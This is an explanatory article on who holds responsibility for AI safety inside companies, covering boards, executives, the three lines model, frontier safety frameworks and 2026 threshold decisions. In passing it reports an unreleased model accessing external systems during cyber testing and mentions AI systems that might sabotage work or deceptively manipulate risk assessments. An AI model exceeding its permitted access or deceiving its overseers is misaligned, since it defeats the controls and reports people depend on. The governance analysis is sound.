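# Who is responsible for AI safety inside companies: boards, executives and staff as AI grows more capable

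## Who can hold responsibility for AI safety in a company

AI safety, as companies use the term, is the work of preventing harm from AI systems. It includes testing what a system can do, restricting what users can get out of it, monitoring it in use and withdrawing it when something goes wrong. Researchers, engineers, risk and legal specialists, auditors, senior executives and the board of directors can all have a part in this work. Some build the safeguards, some comment on them, and a few can block a system's release. Companies divide these roles differently, and the division matters more as AI systems become more capable, because a mistaken release can do more damage. Most of the vocabulary for these roles comes from company law and from risk management in older industries such as banking.

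### Boards, officers and committees

A board of directors is the group of people with legal authority over a company's business. The details vary by country. Delaware, the US state where many large American companies incorporate, is the example here. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section, the board either manages the company or directs those who do. In large companies, the directors nearly always meet from time to time and direct other people who run the company.

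Those other people are the executive officers, led by the chief executive officer (CEO). The board hires and fires them, according to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide. Outsiders cannot tell exactly what powers an officer has from the title alone, because Delaware law leaves titles and duties to the company's bylaws (its internal rules) or a board resolution. A "chief AI safety officer", for example, has whatever powers the company has written down for the post. US securities law instead defines executive officers by function. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of "executive officer"* (2012) includes the president, any vice president in charge of a principal unit or function, and anyone else who makes policy for the company in a similar way.

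Companies have two kinds of committee, often with similar names. A board committee consists only of directors, at least one, and the board can delegate to it almost all of its own authority, though not the power to change the bylaws. A management committee is a group of managers. It usually exists because the CEO or another executive wanted it, and it has the power that this executive delegates to it. The insurer FWD's *Three Lines of Defence* shows the two as separate layers of one chart. A "safety committee" could be either kind, and the quickest way to tell is to look at who sits on it.

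| Body | Who sits on it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Management committee | Managers | The executive who set it up, the CEO, the board |
| CEO | One executive | The board, or a board committee with the authority to do so |
| Board committee | Directors only | The full board |
| Board of directors | Directors, whom shareholders elect | Nobody else in the company, on most business decisions |

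According to the casebook notes in Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, power over management belongs to the board rather than the shareholders. If a CEO approves the release of an AI model, the board can reverse the decision and dismiss the CEO. Shareholders usually can't do either, but a majority of them can remove the directors. A company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, can change this arrangement by giving some of the board's powers to other people or by letting one class of shares elect its own directors.

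The weak point in board oversight is that directors base their decisions on reports that managers write. Delaware law protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith, but also expects them to read the reports critically. A board that hears only that a model "passed its safety tests" has little means of finding out which tests the team left out.

### The three lines model

The three lines model is the best-known answer to that problem. It divides risk work among people who take and manage risks, people who advise and challenge them, and independent auditors who check the whole arrangement. The most widely used version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a worldwide professional association. The IIA published it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense", dropped the last two words in 2020, and on 8 July 2026 replaced the older paper with a new statement addressed chiefly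 to boards, keeping the basic division each time.

Suppose a software company is about to release a language model, a program that answers questions and writes computer code. Customers might be able to use it to break into other people's systems.

The product team, which built the model and is responsible for its risk, is the first line. It tests whether the model can find security holes, adds filters that refuse such requests, and prepares the release. The risk team is the second line. Its security specialists read the test results and object that the testers gave the model ten minutes per task, when a real attacker would leave it running for days. They propose longer tests and help design them. The internal auditor is the third line. She checks whether the company followed its own release policy, not whether the model is too dangerous. She finds out whether the product team ran every required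 test, whether the risk team saw all the results, and whether someone with the authority to sign did so before the launch. She reports her findings to the audit committee of the board, which may then learn things that no manager chose to mention.

Under the IIA's 2020 text, internal auditors stay independent by making no management decisions and giving no assurance (a formal judgement that controls work) on activities they recently ran. If the auditor had helped to write the filters, someone else would have to audit them. The risk team may report straight to the board, but the IIA still counts it as part of management and "never fully independent". The auditor is also less independent than the diagram suggests. In a comment on the draft of the new statement, the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), a membership body for company secretaries and other governance staff, pointed out that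 internal audit commonly answers to the audit committee on the substance of its work and to a senior manager for administration.

The lines describe roles, and one team can have two of them. This has long caused confusion, and the 2026 wording may have added to it. Second-line roles now provide "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", with no list of examples. The risk commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that half the company could fit that description. Information security, for instance, both operates controls and advises on them. An AI safety team that trains models to refuse dangerous requests and also reviews its colleagues' releases would have both roles too, and would partly be reviewing its own work.

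Nobody really knows how well the three lines of defence model works. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) works out who would fill each line at an AI developer, but he found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. He cites a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which three quarters of respondents said their organisation followed the model, though the survey left out people who had never heard of it. The model's popularity is also poor evidence in its favour, because regulators began to recommend it after the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and many firms would have adopted it for that reason alone. Critics say that first-line staff have often earned more by chasing profit than by avoiding harm, and that second-line staff can lack the skill to challenge them and may see only what the first line decides to show. They also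 say that when so many people are involved, everyone can assume that someone else is dealing with the risk. Schuett thinks companies should repair these faults rather than drop the model, which seems fair.

### Doing the work, advising on it, and deciding

The three lines model doesn't specify who can stop a release, which matters a great deal for AI safety. A risk team can "challenge" a product team and still have no power to hold a release back. So it helps to distinguish between doing safety work, advising on it, and having a decision right, which is the formal authority to approve, refuse or stop something.

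The same company might employ a head of safety testing, who designs the security tests and runs them for two months. She finds that the model writes working attack code more often than anyone had expected, and she sends the chief product officer a memo recommending a six-week delay. He reads it carefully, considers a rival's launch, and releases the model on schedule. She had no decision right, so nobody broke a rule, but if the model causes harm, outsiders are likely to ask why she let it through.

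Schuett uses this difference to decide which line a company's lawyers belong to. A legal team belongs to the second line if it has no "decision power" and only supports others, for example by writing opinions. It belongs to the first if it is responsible for the company's compliance. The lawyers and their knowledge may be the same in both cases. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a blog post from a seller of risk-management software, summarizes the three lines: the first makes decisions, the second improves them, and the third gives assurance over how they are made.

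*Who Are Your Section 16 Officers*, by the law firm Williams Mullen, discusses a US securities case about an employee named Prince, who ran a company's mergers and acquisitions programme. The court's analysis suggests that a senior and influential employee may not count as a policy-making officer if he lacks the final say on major decisions. The firm cautions that final decisions on acquisitions are always made at the very top of a company, and that the court left room for the regulator to argue in a later case that influence like Prince's is enough. A safety executive with a senior title and considerable influence, but no final say, could fall into the same grey area.

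A company could give its head of testing a decision right by adding one sentence to its release policy, saying that no model goes out without her written approval. How much power this gives her would depend on the details. The policy might require her approval only for public releases, or also for use by the company's own staff, which can start much earlier. If she has not replied by launch day, the policy might treat her silence as refusal or as consent. Somebody above her can probably override her, and if the CEO can do so in a private conversation, her role is little more than advisory. Requiring the CEO to explain any override to the board in writing would be a real obstacle to overruling her. She also needs some job protection, since a CEO who can replace her at will can get the approval from her successor.

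Directors have the widest decision right but do none of the testing, so they depend on the advice that reaches them. The practical aim is to make clear who has the power to stop a release and to make sure that person hears from the people who know why it should stop. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for AI risk between two or more executives, because that dilutes it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that each risk have a "risk owner", one person responsible for managing it. A risk owner would need a decision right to have much control over the risk.

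### Developers and deployers

The safety decisions a company makes depend on whether it develops or deploys AI. A developer trains AI models, while a deployer uses them in its own business. For example, a bank might sort loan applications with a purchased model, or a hospital might draft letters with one.

A developer's decisions affect everyone who uses its model. The developer chooses what to train, how long to test, who gets access and whether to withdraw the model, and a bad choice can harm people who have never dealt with the company. The hospital has no say in those choices. It decides whether to buy the model, which tasks to give it, which patient records it can read and whether a doctor checks each letter. The hospital can stop using the model at any time, but other customers will still be using it. The three lines also differ between the two organisations. The developer's first line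 is its research or product team. The hospital's first line is the department that sends the letters, whose staff may know very little about AI, and its risk team has to rely largely on what the supplier tells it about testing.

The EU's AI Act draws a related distinction between "providers" and "deployers" of AI systems. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, a deployer is an organisation or person using an AI system under its own authority for anything but private purposes. "Provider" is a wider term than "developer", because it includes a company that has somebody else develop a system and then puts it on the market under its own name. The law firm Freshfields notes that providers carry most of the Act's obligations. The roles apply to each system separately, and *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, points out that one organisation can be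 the provider of one system and the deployer of another. A developer whose own engineers write code with its model is both provider and deployer, and needs someone responsible for each role.

### Capability stages and capability thresholds

Many proposals would change people's duties as AI systems become more capable, and a company applying them would need a way to tell when a system has become more capable. One way is to define broad stages of capability. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a study by an international think tank, uses three. Artificial narrow intelligence, or narrow AI, has limited purposes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new and complex problems about as well as humans or better. Artificial superintelligence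 is AGI that has become independent of humans and pursues its own goals without their understanding or control.

Experts dispute all of these definitions, even within the study itself. Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur whom The Millennium Project consulted, describes superintelligence as an intelligence that far exceeds human powers. A system that outperformed every human expert but still did exactly as its operators told it would fit his description but not the study's own definition. The boundary between narrow AI and AGI is also unclear, since the study counted everything that existed in 2023 as narrow, including chatbots that could already write poems, essays and computer programs. If a company's rules said that the board takes over "at AGI", someone would have to declare that AGI had arrived, and that person would in effect control when the board took over.

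The other way is to set capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous capability. They appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards or approval from higher up. Campos and colleagues describe how to construct a threshold. The company first commits to a risk tolerance, a level of risk it will not exceed. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The company then maps, step by step, how a model could lead to that harm, and looks for something measurable along the way. For example, a panel of experts might estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal gang's chance of getting malware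 into a large company by ten percentage points. That task becomes the trigger in an "if-then" rule: if the model can do the task, the safeguards must meet a required standard of protection. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the trigger and the standard determines the third.

Unlike "at AGI", a rule of this kind can be checked. But a test covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, so Campos and colleagues also want open-ended probing for new ones. The number at the start is a judgement about how much danger is acceptable to other people. Campos and colleagues think regulators should make that judgement, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic aircraft failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. In 2025 they found no AI developer that had explicitly stated its risk tolerance. In the three lines model, the board decides how much risk to accept.

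Thresholds also suit the uneven abilities of AI systems better. In The Millennium Project's study, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the old example of AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go and could look 50 or 60 moves ahead. The same skill in a robot that sends a command to its motors every millisecond would let it plan only about a twentieth of a second ahead. Current models are far more general than AlphaGo, but their dangerous abilities are still uneven, and Campos and colleagues allow for separate limits in separate fields, such as economic damage for cyberattacks and casualties for biological risks. A model might therefore be well past the threshold for hacking but of little use to anyone trying to make a pathogen. The person who owns the cyber risk then has to produce stronger safeguards and may need a more senior signature, while the duties of the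 colleague who owns the biological risk don't change. Companies usually release a model as a whole, though, so if the cyber safeguards are not ready, they have to hold it back or find a way to release it without the dangerous ability.

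## How decisions move upward as AI systems become more capable

A capability threshold changes very little by itself. After staff test a model, someone must judge whether the result crosses the threshold, someone must review the safeguards, someone must approve or refuse the next move, and someone else must be told of the decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, have each published a frontier safety framework that covers these steps. The frameworks differ most in who gives approval and how much outsiders can learn about the decision afterwards.

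### From a test result to a signature

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed chain of the three. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, the chain runs through a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models, published every three to six months. One threshold is a model that could replace the few hundred specialists in the world who could develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Suppose Anthropic's testers begin to suspect that a model can do this.

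Anthropic's subject experts assess the risk, including whether the model has crossed the threshold, and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the CEO and the responsible scaling officer, the member of staff who carries out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether Anthropic goes on developing or releasing the model. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from the board, so directors normally learn of the decision after it has been made. The policy has no rule for disagreements between the CEO and the officer. If both have to agree, the officer can veto the CEO, but the strength of that veto depends on how secure the officer's job is.

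Anthropic's board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that, even if the industry's AI systems together are very dangerous, Anthropic's own model adds little to a danger that rivals would create anyway. The model's abilities don't trigger this rule, so the CEO and the officer could still make the decision for a model that crossed every threshold in the policy, as long as they thought their safeguards were good enough. Someone also has to judge what counts as a "major role", and the people who write the report have some control over how prominent the argument is.

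Outside review begins at the highest threshold, for AI that automates AI research. If a report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need, at least one outside reviewer must read the private version and publish comments. The Trust approves the choice of reviewer. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to respond, so the comments normally arrive after the CEO and the officer have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees a report, and that it may require this later.

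Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. Between reports, the officer approves relevant decisions, and the company publishes a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If only its own staff use a model, the company must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. In the next Risk Report, the company must explain how it made these decisions and whether they still look reasonable.

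The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. At the Critical threshold, a research manager who wants to continue a training run therefore depends on a safety review, as do people planning a release.

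A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across OpenAI conducts that review and can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision, which a board committee can examine. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

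Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called "critical capability levels" and places alert thresholds below them, so that tests give some warning before a model reaches a critical level. Under the February 2025 version, a model that sets off an alert needs a response plan, which internal bodies must approve. Google DeepMind named three councils as examples but did not specify which of them decides in a given case. The third version, from September 2025, extended the company's reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. These reviews rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

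| Step | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crossing a threshold requires | Planned safeguards for that threshold, and an account of them in the Risk Report | Safeguards before release (High) or also during development (Critical) | A response plan, and a safety case before release |
| Who reviews | Internal experts and colleagues; outside reviewers in some cases | Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils |
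| Who decides | CEO and responsible scaling officer; board and Trust if marginal risk is a major argument | CEO or a person the CEO designates | One or more of the councils |
| Who hears of it | Board and Trust, then the public in redacted form | A board committee | Government authorities, as an aim, if a serious risk to the public remains |

All three companies leave themselves a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's framework at the time scored highest, at 34%. The paper found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The scores measure what companies have written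 down, which may differ from what they do.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI had to use the Critical threshold for the first time with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026. On 7 August, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI acted before establishing that Astra was Critical, which is the cautious way to read a threshold that applies during development.

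On 18 August OpenAI announced wider changes. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it tightened the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. It was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the run restarted on 28 August.

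On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The company began giving selected customers access on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. It planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days, with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

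The rollout came 27 days after OpenAI first voiced its doubts and two days after the formal designation. Most of the safety work must have come before the designation, which announced a conclusion rather than starting a review. OpenAI could release the rest of the model by withholding the cyber capabilities from ordinary users.

Under the April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have reviewed the safeguards for Astra's development and again for its release, and the CEO or a delegate should have made the final decision each time. OpenAI made its announcements as a company, which leaves open what the group recommended, whether anyone on it disagreed, who signed, and whether leadership followed the advice. The restart of the big training run on 28 August raises the same questions, because someone had to judge that the new controls were good enough. OpenAI was also rewriting the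 framework while making these decisions, so outsiders need to know which version the reviewers applied and when a new one took effect.

### Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold

The Astra case depended on tests of what one model could do. Anthropic's highest threshold is much harder to measure because it concerns how fast the whole company is making progress. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research.

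Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold increase overall. The rate of progress has doubled if one year brings the 81-fold increase that would normally take two. Doubling researchers' speed may not be enough, because it doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic compares the rate both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest progress it saw without that help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computers, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

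Anthropic has for some time found it difficult to judge whether its models cross this threshold. In a note of 10 February 2026, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the equivalent threshold in the older policy, but that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It reworded the definition in April and again in July. The July change settled an internal question about whether the threshold would apply if progress stayed constant but would have slowed without AI. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That definition is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach, and the company adopted it only months before the threshold became a practical concern.

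In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its progress "by less than a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had seen the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated from the private report's figures that the factor was 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra of METR disagreed. She wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed it, in a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

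The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated the current pace at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's policy also uses a slightly different baseline. Someone has to choose the baseline and decide how to treat the uncertainty, and those choices can determine whether the company has reached the threshold.

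Five days after METR's review, Anthropic changed its position. It was about to sell shares to the public, so its filings with the US securities regulator had to describe the risks. Zinner compares versions of these filings. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Acting on expectations makes sense, since a faster trend shows up in test scores only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic had written in a system card (the safety document published with a model) dated 9 November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

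Both can be true, but Anthropic's promises on outside review and on delaying development apply to a "highly capable" *model*, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold and no single model has, it is unclear whether those promises now apply. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications". It also used "we" for the determination, so the wording doesn't show whether the CEO and the officer made it, or whether the board took part. Zinner found no separate announcement by 12 November. A week later, the day before the shares were due to start trading, the company said it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

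Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to its review, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but the argument also suits a company with trade secrets. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report, notes that Anthropic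 had the right to veto publication altogether, though it redacted nothing.

### Who can rewrite the thresholds

Companies that set their own thresholds can also change them. At Anthropic, the CEO and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic (2026) announced the most disputed change, version 3 of the policy, on 24 February 2026.

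*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause AI development. The first version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), from 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment was already looser by May 2025. Under version 2.2, if a model needed stricter safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would act promptly to bring the risk down to acceptable levels in the meantime. Version 3 replaced the general pledge with a list of situations in which Anthropic would delay.

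Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful one stops and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened at the time, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also says that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid.

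Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It promises no delay if a rival is close and careless, or if it doesn't know how close or careful the rival is. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Anthropic also states that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but the same executives would make that decision.

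Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defended Anthropic's change to its policy on the day it was announced. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset that the policy no longer felt like a set of hard commitments. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that employees had not talked about the policy this way. In almost every conversation, he wrote, they had called it an explicit commitment and said he should hold the company to it.

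Both are probably right. The legal text always allowed the company to revise the pledge, and the staff's assurances gave people reason to think it would not. More seriously, the new policy is harder for outsiders to check. The old pledge depended on whether the safeguards were ready, which an informed outsider could at least examine. The new policy also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which the company judges partly from private information. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that developers who measure their risk against competitors could weaken their standards together, since each can point to the others.

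The claim that pausing would ruin a developer is also uncertain. OpenAI restarted its big training run ten days after announcing the pause and launched Astra the following week. The short pause evidently didn't ruin the company, although a year-long one might. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes a letter to investors in which Anthropic's founders acknowledged that safe development might require a slower pace, especially when AI is driving progress.

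Other companies have rewritten their frameworks too. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Once a company drops a risk category, even an alarming test result in it does not start the approval chain. Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments across the industry had become weaker without a clear explanation, and that without a log of changes outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic publishes such a log, so outsiders can follow the rewording of its research threshold.

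### Proposals that give people duties at each stage

Anthropic's policy also includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. These recommendations show how duties might spread through a company as its models improve. At the first threshold, for models that help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the work falls mainly to the staff who build filters and protect the model from theft. When staff rely heavily on AI systems that could sabotage the company's work, engineers also have to review code and monitor what the models do internally. At the threshold for automated research, the recommended controls extend to every insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that nobody can use an unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe. The CEO can hardly enforce that rule, so the board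 or someone outside management would have to.

At that level the reviewers also have to question their evidence, because AI systems might have done much of the analysis in the risk assessment, and a deceptive system could have manipulated it. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of proof. It plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also set a goal of finding more ways round its own safeguards than outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early, by its own assessment.

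A developer's staff can use a new AI model for months before the public does, but much of the approval chain in older frameworks begins only at launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, focuses on this period. It proposes rules on who inside the company may use an unreleased model and for what, a team to apply the rules, and a separate oversight board. Anthropic now also reviews a model before internal use, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on this process.

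*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the fullest design for moving decisions upward, though it was not written for an ordinary company. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has taken control of AGI development and considers how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it should exist. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

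In her design, technical teams report to the project's leadership at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They also report whenever they increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of specified capabilities. These reporting thresholds, or tripwires, are well below the level at which the project must stop, so leaders have time to act. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's own framework has prompted new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

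One proposal is that urgent reports should go quickly to the board, the internal auditors and the risk monitoring team. It is modelled on CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 account, any official could write a message, and one agency delivered it to all recipients at once. A company could copy this system at little cost, and it would prevent a manager from holding back a bad test result.

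Either technical staff or leaders can trigger an emergency pause. The project's team must also present a safety case at formal checkpoints before moving to the next stage of development. This reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's rule on competitors, where the company's promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence of a lead. A board of technical experts can approve or refuse new training runs and any extension of what the AI systems may do. It also limits how much AI may speed up the research, and oversight must increase as the research speeds up.

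Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board this authority by law, which an ordinary company can't arrange. But directors of a Delaware company can already stop a training run, and their difficulty is more likely to be judging the safety case.

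## What boards and board committees can decide

Besides overruling or dismissing a CEO, directors can act before a dangerous model is ready. They can limit how much risk the company accepts and require managers to ask permission for training runs beyond a set size. They can require a board vote before the company releases a model above a certain threshold. They can also demand reports and hire outside experts who answer to them instead of the CEO.

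Boards need to decide in advance which releases they will vote on, because most meet only every month or two, while the largest developers now release new models every few weeks. If directors voted on every model, they would either constantly delay the company or approve releases without much thought. If they reserve no votes, every release goes ahead unless they step in, which they can only do if they hear of the danger in time. A sensible compromise is to require a vote only on the few models that cross a serious threshold, and to give that vote to a small committee whose members can learn the subject and meet at short notice.

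### The removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors had no seats on its board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used the board's strongest power and removed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave the public little further explanation. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

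The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had the legal discretion to remove Altman, although his conduct did not require it. It also found that the decision did not arise from worries about product safety or the pace of development, so the episode is not evidence of how a board would fare if it blocked a dangerous model. It does show that a board needs its staff to accept its decisions. OpenAI's engineers could move to another company within days, and many had money at stake in a planned sale of employees' shares. The directors might have lasted longer if they had explained their decision and lined up a successor whom the staff respected.

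### The duty to watch for serious risks

Directors of Delaware companies have a legal duty of oversight, which goes back to the *Caremark* decision of 1996. They can breach it by making no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, or by having such a system and knowingly ignoring its warnings. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, not just carelessness, so most of these suits fail early.

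One suit that survived was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), over a listeria outbreak from Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. Managers had known of positive tests, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule that managers must pass on such results. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because safe food was essential to a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a lower court reached a similar decision about Boeing, whose board had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety before the first of two 737 MAX crashes. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

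Directors of an AI developer could hardly claim that dangerous capabilities are a side issue for their business. To meet their oversight duty, they would need a committee with safety in its charter, scheduled reports, a rule that bad test results go to the board, and minutes of their discussions. The duty is mainly to get information and heed it. If directors consider the evidence and then decide in good faith to accept a large risk, a court will usually leave the decision alone.

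The duty is also weaker where no law requires the precaution. After hackers compromised the software firm SolarWinds in 2020, investors sued its directors for neglecting cybersecurity. A Delaware court dismissed the suit in 2022, although the responsible committee had not reported to the full board on cybersecurity for more than two years. The court found no bad faith and noted that the company had not broken any cybersecurity law. By that reasoning, directors face more legal risk for skipping a safety test that the law requires than one that only company policy requires. Because the duty protects the company and its shareholders, an outsider harmed by a model can't use it to sue the directors. A 2023 decision about McDonald's held that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas, which could apply to a safety executive.

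### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose founding documents name a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors must balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that this gives the board legal room to consider harm to outsiders when it decides whether to deploy a system.

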